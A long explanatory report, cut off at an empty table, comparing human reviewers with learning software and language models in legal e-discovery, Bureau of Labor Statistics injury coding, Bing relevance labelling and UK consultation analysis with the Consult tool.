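Blair and Maron tested keyword searching. Many lawyers would have recommended reading every document instead, and Roitblat and colleagues had a chance to test that approach when the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI. The US Department of Justice asked for documents to decide whether the deal would harm competition. A team of 225 lawyers reviewed the files for about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, at a cost of $13.6 million.

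About two years later, the researchers drew 5,000 of the documents at random and gave them to two new teams, each with five experienced reviewers, who did not see the original decisions. The original lawyers had marked 488 of the 5,000 as relevant. Team A marked 49% of those 488 as relevant, and Team B 54%. The new teams did not agree much with each other either. Between them they marked 2,067 documents as relevant, but both marked only 580, and their kappa was 0.24.

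Patrick Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study, reviewed the 1,487 documents on which the new teams disagreed and decided which were relevant. This brought the total judged relevant to 955. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, later used the combined judgments as reference answers and calculated a recall of 77% for Team A and 84% for Team B. The same teams scored about 50% or about 80%, depending on whose answers counted as correct. The higher scores are biased in the teams' favor, because 580 of the 955 documents counted as relevant only because both teams had marked them relevant, and nobody checked those decisions.

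By the same standard, the original review found 216 of the 955, or 23%. The new teams marked 24% and 29% of the sample as relevant, while the original lawyers had marked 10%, so the new teams probably defined relevance more broadly. The 23% is therefore not a fair measure of the share of the government's requested documents that the 225 original lawyers found.

Two companies also ran their software on the whole collection. Measured against the original decisions, the programs had a recall of 46% and 53%, about the same as the new teams, and a precision of 27% and 29%, compared with 20% and 18% for the teams. The comparison was not quite fair, because one of the programs had used Oot's adjudicated answers. Roitblat and colleagues based their argument on agreement because they did not believe that anyone knew which documents were truly relevant. They reasoned that if having lawyers read every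 document is a reasonable way to search, then so is using software that agrees with those lawyers as often as a second set of lawyers does. Under this argument, software has to match human performance to be legally acceptable, and that standard was not high because the lawyers agreed so little.

### Manual against technology-assisted review

In *technology-assisted review*, people label some of the documents and a program learns from the labels how to judge the rest. The National Law Review describes two common forms. In the older form, people label a set of examples and the program sorts or ranks everything else. In the newer form, the program keeps sending people the documents it rates most likely to be relevant, until they have seen nearly all the relevant ones.

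Grossman and Cormack compared this kind of review with ordinary reading, using data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual exercise hosted by NIST. The organisers had given 11 teams 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, along with seven invented requests for documents. Grossman and Cormack took the results of two teams, the University of Waterloo and a San Francisco firm called H5, on five of the requests. People on these teams had read about 2% of the collection per request. For the human baseline, Grossman and Cormack used reviewers who had judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request for the organisers, and estimated from those judgments how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

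| Subject of request | Human reviewers | Manual recall / precision | Technology-assisted recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 76% / 5% | 78% / 91% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | Law students | 80% / 27% | 67% / 88% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25% / 13% | 87% / 69% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 37% / 26% | 76% / 84% |
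| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79% / 89% | 76% / 91% |
| **Average** | | **59% / 32%** | **77% / 85%** |

The advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the advantage in average recall was not statistically significant. A reviewer would not have to be very careless to produce the human precision of 5% on the first request, because only about 2,500 documents in the collection were relevant to it. A reviewer who wrongly marked 4% of the others as relevant would pick out about 33,000 irrelevant documents, far more than the number of relevant ones.

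Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged that 65% were plainly relevant, including an email asking a colleague for $80 in fantasy football dues. Another 31% were relevant once the reviewer applied the written guidelines, and only 4% were open to debate. They developed the argument in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, attributing most disagreement between reviewers to human error. Other researchers thought relevance was inherently fuzzy, and the blog e-Discovery Team contrasted the two views in *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012).

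### Objections to the 2011 comparison

Some critics objected that the human reviewers included inexperienced student volunteers. But the students' recall was 76% and 80%, while the professionals' was 25% and 37% on two of their three requests. The requests differed in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that students are better, but inexperience can't explain the professionals' low scores. Grossman and Cormack added that the reviewers had more detailed guidance than the teams, including the names of the transactions to look for.

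The organisers' method of settling disputed documents is harder to assess. The reviewers' decisions stood as the reference answers unless a team appealed, in which case a senior lawyer decided. The teams argued their appeals in writing, and the reviewers took no part. The teams could also consult the same lawyer for up to ten hours while they worked. According to Roitblat and colleagues, about 80% of appeals succeeded in the previous year's exercise, possibly because the reviewers were often wrong or because the senior lawyer heard only one side. Grossman and Cormack replied that the procedure favoured the reviewers, because any mistake that no team appealed counted as a correct answer. Without appeals the reviewers would indeed have scored 100%, but the teams may still have persuaded the senior lawyer in some doubtful cases.

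The choice of teams matters more to prospective buyers of such software. Grossman and Cormack picked the two of the 11 teams that seemed most likely to show that technology could beat manual review, and they knew that these two had the best results on the requests in question. Cormack had also worked on Waterloo's entry. Across all 24 sets of results submitted, average recall was 41% and precision 51%, so the typical entry found fewer relevant documents than the human reviewers did, though some entries were deliberately low-effort. Grossman and Cormack answered that they had only set out to show that technology-assisted review *can* do better, and they corrected their significance tests for having chosen from 11 teams. The correction deals with the statistical problem, but the buyer of an average product would still have been wrong to expect 77% recall.

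Finally, the technology-assisted reviews involved a lot of human work. At Waterloo, a person read every document the team handed over. The study therefore compared people using good software with people reading unaided, so it can't show how the software would have done alone.

In 2020, Robert Keeling, a litigator, and his colleagues took up this last point and reported that when lawyers checked a program's selections, precision rose from 81% to 96% and recall fell by less than three points. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, recalculated the figures and found that precision had risen only to 89%, while recall had fallen from 75% to 72%. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, in *Humans Against the Machines*, denied making an error. In either case, lawyers who only check a program's selections can't raise recall, because they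 can reject documents but can't add any.

### What the courts required

Courts had accepted the software long before this argument took place. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails, the employees objected that the company had no standard for judging whether its program was reliable. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved the use of the program anyway on 24 February 2012, in what appears to have been the first such ruling by an American court.

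Peck wrote that the aim was for a review method to beat the alternatives on both measures, not to be perfect, while keeping the expense in line with what was at stake. Grossman and Cormack reproduce the passage in *Selected Court Citations*. Peck cited their 2011 article, which he had commented on in draft, and relied on the Verizon study. The company had proposed to stop training the program after seven rounds and to review only the top 40,000 emails, but Peck refused to decide in advance that this would be enough. Outsourcing Law (2012), a trade website, called the ruling bad news for firms that sell large amounts of reviewers' time.

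Other courts followed, including the US Tax Court in 2016 and a federal court in Illinois in 2018, and cited the 2011 article in support. In principle, they hold people and software to the same standard of a reasonable search at a proportionate cost, with no fixed minimum for recall. In practice, lawyers who use software usually estimate its recall from a sample and treat 75% to 80% as adequate, while those who rely on manual review seem to be asked for a figure much less often. One exception was another 2012 case, in which a federal judge remarked that she would have had more confidence in a party's manual review if it had tested the results.

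### Language models in document review

A language model can review documents without learning from labelled examples. A lawyer writes instructions, much like the protocol given to human reviewers, and the model applies them to each document. *Beyond the Bar*, an early study by the software company Relativity and Redgrave Data, tried this with GPT-4 in a live legal case and found the model competitive with contract lawyers, temporary staff hired to read documents.

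In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a larger comparison, led by Robert Keeling, who had defended human reviewers in 2020. It compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Keeling writes in *Results Are In* that the researchers chose a deliberately difficult set of documents and a nuanced standard of relevance, under which mentioning opioids or drug sales was not enough. One review used aiR, Relativity's language-model tool. The other used an older Relativity program that learns from labels, together with a review team of 24 people, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. An independent expert then read 1,000 documents chosen at random and found 73 relevant.

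*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives the recall and precision of both reviews. The other figures here follow from those.

| | Relevant documents found, out of 73 | Irrelevant documents selected | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract lawyers with older software** | 47 | 73 | 64.4% | 39.2% | 0.49 |
| **aiR** | 64 | 160 | 87.7% | 28.6% | 0.43 |

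The 95% confidence intervals for recall don't overlap (52% to 75% for the lawyers, 78% to 94% for aiR), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the lawyers had a higher F1 score, because aiR selected more irrelevant documents. Over the whole collection, using aiR would mean handing over roughly 7,200 irrelevant documents, compared with about 3,300 for the lawyers. A party that mainly fears being accused of hiding evidence might accept that, but one with trade secrets in its files might not.

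Nearly everyone involved has an interest in the result. Relativity sells both programs. In *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, it promotes the study as independent and advertises that lawyers spend about 98% less time on review. Cimplifi says in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that it supported the study as a "neutral participant". Cormack and Grossman, who examined Redgrave's data, do not say who paid for it. They invented a competing method, continuous active learning, and conclude that it does as well as aiR or better.

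Their main objection is that the older program's selections counted only if a contract lawyer also marked them as relevant, whereas aiR's counted without any human check. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no program whose selections they checked could have reached a recall much above 64%. When Cormack and Grossman also applied the lawyers' decisions to aiR's selections, its recall fell to 59.5%. Without the human check, aiR's recall was 88% and the older program's was 97%, though using the older program that way would probably cost too much.

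This is a good objection to the claim that aiR is better software. It matters less to a firm deciding whether to replace its contract lawyers, because the documents those lawyers wrongly reject are part of what the firm wants to measure. For that firm, Redgrave was right to compare the whole process with people to the whole process without them.

The firm would still need to know whether the lawyers were wrong or just disagreed with the expert about what was relevant. Cormack and Grossman stress the second possibility, and say that disagreement doesn't make either review unreasonable. They judged human reviewers more harshly in 2011. They measure agreement by *overlap*, the number of documents that both sides mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one side marks. The contract lawyers' overlap with the expert was 0.32. aiR's was 0.42 on a stricter setting that left out documents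 it rated as marginal. So aiR was closer to the expert than the lawyers were even without those documents, although the person who wrote its instructions may simply have understood the expert better.

Cormack and Grossman trained their own method on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, and it reached an overlap of 0.36 with the expert, slightly better than the lawyers themselves. A program trained on many inconsistent decisions can learn what they have in common without repeating all of the individual mistakes. A firm with mediocre reviewers may therefore be able to improve on their work with software that is older and much cheaper than a language model.

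All these figures come from one case, one team of reviewers and one set of instructions, which Redgrave keeps confidential. The opioid lawsuits also received so much publicity that the results may not apply to a little-known dispute. A firm that buys aiR and writes its own instructions can't assume that the software will find 88% of the relevant documents. To estimate that percentage, the firm would need an expert to read a random sample from its own case. If 7.3% of the documents were relevant, as in Mallinckrodt's case, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 73 relevant ones on which to base the estimate.

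## Labelling at scale: injury records and search results

Each lawsuit needs a new definition of relevance, but organisations that label the same kind of record year after year can use one careful measurement of their labellers' accuracy for much longer. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics made such a measurement for injury reports, and Microsoft made one for Bing's search results. Both found software that was more accurate than their labellers and then gave it much of the work.

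### Coding workplace injuries

The Bureau's annual survey of employers collects 200,000 to 300,000 short descriptions of work injuries and illnesses. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a nurse who strained their lower back trying to catch a patient who had slipped on the way into a wheelchair. The Bureau assigns each description up to six codes: the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury (a strain), the part of the body (lower back), the event (overexertion in catching), the source (the patient) and any secondary source.

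Until 2014, staff assigned all the codes. Some descriptions are ambiguous. A "firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two occupations, and the system allows only one.

To measure the coding's accuracy, the Bureau drew 1,000 reports at random from 2011. It hid the original codes and sent each report to three coding experts in different regions, who coded it independently. On average, two experts gave the same code only 70.4% of the time, so by the reasoning used earlier for noise audits, their average error rate was at least about 15%. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements, and their decisions became the reference answers.

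The human baseline was the set of codes the Bureau had originally assigned in its ordinary work. The process that produced them included automatic consistency checks and reviews at state and national level, so they were probably more accurate than a single coder's would have been.

Measure, an economist at the Bureau, compared these codes with those assigned by two programs, which the Bureau calls autocoders. The older one weights each word or word fragment in the report and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible code. The newer one, a neural network, also uses word order and context.

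| Code | Staff | Older autocoder | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | not available | 85.0% |

On average across the six tasks, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than the staff. The staff's event codes were wrong nearly half the time, even after all the reviews.

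Many of those mistakes were still in the right broad category, which is given by the first two digits of a code. The staff chose the right category for 82.1% of events. The older autocoder, which had beaten them by nine points on detailed event codes, did so for 81.4%, and it was also slightly behind on source. Its mistakes were therefore more often serious, and someone who used only the broad categories would have gained nothing from it on those two codes. The neural network was ahead of the staff at both levels.

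Both programs had learned from about 1.3 million reports that the Bureau's staff had coded or reviewed. They probably made fewer mistakes than the staff for the same reason that Cormack and Grossman's program made fewer than the contract lawyers whose decisions it was trained on. The test would not detect mistakes that everyone at the Bureau shared, including its experts.

### Letting the program code only what it is sure of

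The Bureau could divide the reports between its staff and the program. The older autocoder gives a probability with each code, and Measure explains in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* that these probabilities roughly matched how often the codes were right. The Bureau could therefore set a *confidence threshold*. If the probability is above the threshold, the program's code stands, and if not, a person codes the report. To choose the threshold, the Bureau tried each value from 0 to 100%, scored the resulting mixture of human and machine codes against the experts' answers, and looked for the value that gave the best overall quality.

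Suppose an office does this with 1,000 reports and gets these invented results.

| Program's confidence | Reports | Program right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 570 (95%) | 480 (80%) |
| Medium | 200 | 130 (65%) | 110 (55%) |
| Low | 200 | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **760 (76%)** | **680 (68%)** |

If the program codes the high and medium groups and the staff code the rest, 570 + 130 + 90 = 790 reports get the right code. That is more than either could get right alone, and the staff have only a fifth of the work left.

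To find this threshold, the office needs to know the staff's accuracy in each group. If it knew only their overall figure of 68%, it might also give them the medium group, because the program gets only 65% of those reports right. The total would then fall to 770, because reports that are hard for the program tend to be hard for people too.

*Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, from the Data Science Campus of Britain's Office for National Statistics, reports two figures for systems like this. The *match rate* is the share of entries that a program can classify with enough confidence, and *matched accuracy* is the share of those that it gets right. In the example above, the best threshold gives a match rate of 80% and a matched accuracy of 87.5%. A stricter threshold would change these to 60% and 95%. A software company that advertises 95% accuracy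 should therefore also say how many cases the program left for someone else to classify.

An organisation can use thresholds with a language model too, if it can get a meaningful confidence figure for each answer. It would have to check on its own cases that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

### How the automated share grew, and twice fell

The Bureau introduced automatic coding gradually. According to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, the Bureau first used the program only to review codes. It then automated some occupation codes, then codes for the nature of the injury and the part of the body, and left those for events and sources until later. Measure recommended holding back a sample of reports and continually reassessing the program on that sample.

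The percentages below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 25 | 14 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 73 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 66 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 94 | 95 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 93 |
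| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 81 |

Measure said staff were using the time they saved to contact companies whose answers they needed and to review the coded results, according to Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019).

The pandemic may have caused the fall in 2020, since it must have produced many reports unlike those the program had learned from. The fall in 2023 is easier to explain, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a new classification of injuries for that year. The automated share fell for every kind of injury code but rose for occupations, which have their own classification. Measure had warned six years earlier that a new classification system could force a return to manual coding, because there would be too few examples to train on. An office that had dismissed its coders would have had trouble coding the reports left for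 manual coding, or producing the examples needed to retrain the program.

By then the Bureau was using a language model. In 2021 it took an open-source model already trained on general text and trained it further on its own injury reports. That year the automated share of event codes rose from 66% to 95%. Oh mentions a concern that the model may have picked up biases from the internet text it was first trained on, but gives no accuracy figures for the model. Measure's paper compares only the two earlier programs with staff.

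### Asking the people who searched

Bing's engineers train the search engine and compare versions of it using *relevance labels*, which are judgments of how useful a web page is for a particular search. For years Bing bought most of its labels from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. But a crowd worker has to guess what the searcher wanted. If workers regularly misunderstand a certain kind of search, buying more labels from them will not correct the mistake.

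*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) took its reference answers from the searchers themselves. Microsoft employees and contractors rated results during their normal searches, and members of the public also sent feedback. The searchers marked at least two results per search as good, neutral or bad, at or near the time they needed the information. Their ratings produced about 2.5 million pairs, in about ten languages, in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller's accuracy could be measured by how often their labels put the preferred result first, whereas the alternative annotator test rewards a model for agreeing with other labellers.

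The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, published their results relative to a typical crowd worker.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Speed of output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 times | 1/20 |

The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality, so they were a demanding comparison. The table does not give anyone's actual accuracy, but since nobody can be right more than 100% of the time, a gain of 28% means typical crowd workers were right at most about 78% of the time. The table also gives no margins of error, and the model had the best-performing instructions from a series of private experiments, so its small lead over the employees is less certain than its large lead over typical crowd workers. But its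 labels cost 1/160 as much as the employees' labels, so Bing would have had good reason to use it even if the two had been equally accurate.

The searchers had also described what they were looking for. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the labels would be less accurate for ordinary searches, which come without a description.

### What a change of wording did

Bing's instructions are private, so the researchers tested the effect of wording on public data. They took 3,000 search-document pairs from the 2004 edition of TREC, the exercise that later supplied the Enron comparison. TREC's assessors had labelled the documents for searches they devised themselves. GPT-4 labelled the same pairs under 32 versions of the instructions, one for each combination of five optional features, and its kappa with the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64.

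Asking the model to rate topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling the model it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and asking it to imagine five judges lowered kappa by 0.13.

The researchers then wrote 42 paraphrases of the best instructions, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They could not tell from reading the paraphrases which would do better. In an older study, two groups of trained assessors agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.52, so on this rough comparison, the model could score from slightly below human agreement to well above it, depending on the wording. An organisation can benefit from trying several wordings if it has reference answers to test them against. When the researchers picked the best paraphrase on half of the documents, it beat the original wording on the other half in 989 of 1,000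 random splits.

The choice of documents also affected how good the model looked. Two-thirds of the documents in this sample were relevant, and under the best of the 32 versions, 94% of the documents the model called relevant really were. But only about 6% of the 311,000 labels in the full collection were for relevant documents. The published figures imply that the model wrongly accepted about one in ten irrelevant documents. At that rate, roughly two-thirds of the documents it called relevant in the full collection would be irrelevant.

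### What Bing did with the model

Since late 2022, Bing has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline measurements, which don't involve live users. Every week trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent work, and a specialist team investigates any change in how often the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors. Bing also has the model relabel a fixed set of searches regularly, so that engineers quickly notice if its behaviour changes.

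The engineers retrained parts of the search engine on the model's labels and, by their own estimate, made about six months' worth of progress in one step. They could also measure smaller improvements than before, because they could get many more labels.

### The answer key as a ceiling

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) objects to using a model's labels as reference answers. Soboroff works at NIST, which runs TREC. He argues that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as searching, so anyone who trusted a model to judge results would use it as the search engine. He also argues that no system can score higher than the reference answers, because the test counts every correction to them as a mistake.

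Suppose a model labels 90% of documents correctly and its labels become the key. A new system that is right 95% of the time, and makes unrelated mistakes, would match the key on

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of documents.

The old model would match its own key 100% of the time, so Soboroff is right that the better system would look worse than the one it was meant to replace. But a third system that is right 80% of the time would match the key only 74% of the time, so the key would still rank the new system above it. As in the insurer's test, mistakes in the key seriously distort a comparison only if one side shares them.

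Soboroff accepts that human answer keys impose a ceiling too, and notes that a test can show a model beating people if the people tested did not write the key. Bing's comparison of labellers meets this condition because the key came from the searchers. Soboroff's objection applies to Bing's next step, using the model's labels to judge new versions of its search engine.

### When similar models produce and judge the results

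Search engines increasingly use language models to rank results, so the system under test may well share the mistakes of the model that judges it, a problem called *circularity*. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raised it early and considered two answers. The judging model might be too expensive to use in a search engine, or it might have information that the search engine lacks. The first answer fails if the search engine limits the cost by using the expensive model only to reorder its top few results. The second is more promising, and Soboroff also accepts it, for example when the judge was trained on human labels for the same searches.

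The dispute became sharper after TREC's 2024 exercise. A team led by Shivani Upadhyay compared human labels with those from UMBRELA, an open-source tool modelled on Bing's method, and concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well search systems perform. The evidence was a high *Kendall's tau*, which measures how similarly two sets of labels rank the same systems:

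tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If the rankings are identical, tau is 1. Here it was 0.89, so the two sets of labels disagreed about which system was better in roughly 5% of pairs.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, replied that much of this agreement came from systems that were easy to tell apart. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, and the two sets of labels disagreed on 24% of pairs. Developers care most about these systems because they want to know whether a new one improves on them. Part of the disagreement may have been chance, since people had judged only 27 searches.

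Clarke's team had also entered a system built to exploit automatic judging. It used a language model to grade the results of 15 preliminary searches, then ranked them by grade. The system came fifth when UMBRELA judged the results and 28th when people did.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's own labels, on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where the two sets of labels put seven of the ten pairs of systems in opposite orders.

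The inflated scores are strong evidence of circularity. The fall in tau is weaker evidence, because reordering every system's results with the same tool also made the systems more alike, so any two judges would find them harder to rank. People did judge the reordered results to be better, so a company could sensibly use such a model in its search engine, but it would need another way to measure the improvement.

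Thomas and colleagues had acknowledged that developers might end up fitting a search engine to the model's quirks. They said this was not yet a problem at Bing, because the model matched searchers' preferences more closely than other labellers did, but that it could become one as language models were used more in ranking. Bing can check for this only while it keeps collecting searchers' judgments.

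### Evidence from 2026

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had eight ranking models judge themselves and one another. Each model rated itself highest, then models from its own family, then the rest. A model will almost inevitably rate its own ranking highly, so the bias toward the same family is more informative. The ranking models also did at least as well as UMBRELA in around 40% to 50% of comparisons, which supports Soboroff's view that ranking and judging are the same task.

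The evidence is less clear when models write answers instead of ranking documents. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had three models judge the same answers, so differences in quality could not explain a judge's preference. When an answer avoided a planted false claim, the model that wrote it objected 4.3 percentage points less often than the other two did. The study attributes this gap to a mismatch between its labels and the judges' broader task, not to leniency.

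*User as Code* (2026), a study of software that remembers facts about its users, first used Google's Gemini both to write and to judge the answers, then repeated the judging with Anthropic's Claude. Scores fell by two to six points on one test and by less than two on the other, but the ranking of the systems remained stable. Every system in the study used Gemini to write its answers, so any bias Gemini has towards its own writing would have raised all their scores. The stable ranking therefore doesn't show that Gemini would judge fairly between a Gemini product and a rival's.

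*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) compared search configurations on four datasets and found that a model's labels distorted every configuration's score by about the same amount, which preserved their ranking. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a test on documents in Brazilian Portuguese, the model overrated the relevance of results. Using its labels to rank search systems worked acceptably for measures that reward putting good results near the top, but not for the share of the first ten results that were relevant.

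Agreement is also weaker for individual searches. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a large comparison using UMBRELA in which model and human labels ranked systems similarly overall but less similarly on single topics. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft had found much the same in the TREC data, where tau was 0.77 to 0.86 for ranking systems but only 0.42 to 0.44 for ranking searches by difficulty. A company can therefore trust a model's labels more for deciding which of two search engines is better than for identifying which searches return poor results.

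Using a judge from a different model family should reduce circularity. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for grading written reports, withstood a test designed to expose circularity when it combined this precaution with checks against source documents. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, used a blinded audit to check its model judge. It treats the audit result as valid only for the exact combination of model version, instructions, scoring scale and threshold, so an organisation that updates its judge would need a new audit.

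TREC still used human assessors in 2025. They graded each document from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of a question it answered (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). The organisers also added a task in which participants submitted their own relevance judgments.

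## Public consultations in Britain: civil servants and models sorting the same replies

Microsoft could check Bing's labellers against the people who had made the searches, but a government running a public consultation can't ask 50,000 people what they each meant. It has to rely on officials to read the replies, and officials often interpret the same reply differently.

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 replies. Many questions ask people to answer in their own words. To analyse the answers, officials read a sample and draw up a list of themes. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". They then read every reply, tick any themes it mentions, and report how often each theme came up.

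The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built a language-model tool called Consult to sort consultation replies, and the Department for Transport built its own. In both tools, the models propose themes, officials revise the list, and the models then mark which themes appear in each reply. Both teams compared their tool's answers with people's, but in some comparisons those people could see the tool's answers before giving their own.

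### Scoring one reply at a time

Both teams calculate an F1 score for each reply and then take the average. The Incubator's reports give a small example. For one reply, Consult ticks themes A and B, and a reviewer ticks A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes are right, so its precision is 100%, but it found only two of the three, so its recall is 67%:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ (1 + 0.67) = 0.8

For another reply, both tick B and D, and the F1 is 1. For a third, neither ticks anything, so F1 is undefined and the Incubator leaves the reply out. The average of the other two is 0.9. Averaging by reply prevents a few long replies with many themes from dominating the result.

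If Consult were treated as correct instead of the reviewer, precision and recall would swap and F1 would stay the same. The Incubator can therefore also use F1 to measure how closely two reviewers agree, without treating either as correct.

### The first tests of Consult

In a public record of how Consult works, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes the earliest comparison of Consult with people, a test completed in November 2024. Two policy advisers each labelled 200 replies to each of three questions from a past consultation, and a senior adviser's labels served as the reference. The two advisers chose the same themes as the senior adviser 70% to 73% of the time, while Consult, which then used OpenAI's GPT-4o, did so 62% of the time. The two advisers also agreed with each other 62% of the time.

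The two advisers seem to have labelled the replies from scratch, because they skipped some replies and put some labels in the wrong place. These mistakes affected 29 of their 1,200 answers. The lower-scoring adviser still scored eight points above Consult, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance with 600 replies, although DSIT considered Consult comparable with one of the advisers. Consult took three minutes, while people took six hours.

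In its later evaluations, the Incubator instead showed reviewers each reply with Consult's themes already ticked, and they changed any they disagreed with. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first of these evaluations on a live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six officials divided the replies between them and left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of replies. The F1 score between Consult's themes and the edited version was 0.76.

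Only one official read each reply, so there was no measure of how closely two officials would have agreed. For comparison, Makinson and colleagues used an earlier, unpublished evaluation, which may well be the 2024 test. In it, two reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 and chose identical themes 62% of the time. They agreed with each other slightly more than Consult agreed with a reviewer, but the two figures come from different consultations, and replies to some questions are much easier to sort than others.

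The evaluation also measured how the reviewers' edits changed the ranking of themes, on the grounds that policy depends more on which themes are most common than on exact counts. Across the six questions, themes moved an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places. In four questions, one theme moved four or five places. In the question used as an illustration, no theme moved more than one place, but the top two swapped. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times, and after the reviewers' edits the counts were 250 and 329. An official relying on Consult's unedited counts would have told ministers that A was the most common view.

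Consult ticked "Other" only 47 times, while the reviewers ticked it 793 times, usually because they saw a point that the list of themes didn't cover. When they went back to these replies, they often found the missing theme in Consult's original long list, which had been cut down before the sorting began. They concluded that they should have changed the list less.

### The water review

The Independent Water Commission received just over 50,000 responses in 2025. This time two groups of reviewers edited Consult's ticks on the same replies. In *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the UK government announced that Consult was at least as accurate as people. It reported that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

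These two percentages are not comparable because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. A third group of people would also have matched at least one of the first two more often than those two matched each other.

The fairer figures are in *Insights*, the Incubator's online list of its evaluations. The reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of replies. If those were the rates for the two groups, the share of replies that both groups left alone was

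64% + 69% − 83% = 50%

The two groups agreed on 55% of replies, including 50% on which both had accepted Consult's answer. Both groups changed the answer on another 17%, but they made the same change on only about 5% of all replies, so when both thought Consult was wrong, they usually disagreed about the right answer.

Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Independent Water Commission (2025) cited the evaluation as evidence that the tool was good enough to use. The commission's own policy experts, rather than Consult, read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups one by one.

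The Commission published the themes with the percentage of answers that mentioned each one. On one question with 361 written answers, the third, fourth and fifth most common themes appeared in 11%, 10% and 9% of answers. One percentage point is about four answers, so a few labelling errors could change the order.

### Pathways to Work

The largest evaluation used replies to the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on reforms to health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) was meant to help the department decide whether to use Consult on all the replies. The evaluation had two phases and 125 reviewers. In the first phase, two people separately edited the themes Consult had ticked for 1,000 replies to each of 17 questions. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. In the second phase, one person edited Consult's ticks on up to 5,000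 replies per question, or 70,738 in all. The Incubator calculated agreement between people from the first phase, and agreement between people and Consult from the second.

| Consultation | F1, Consult and a reviewer | F1, two reviewers | Identical themes, Consult and a reviewer | Identical themes, two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
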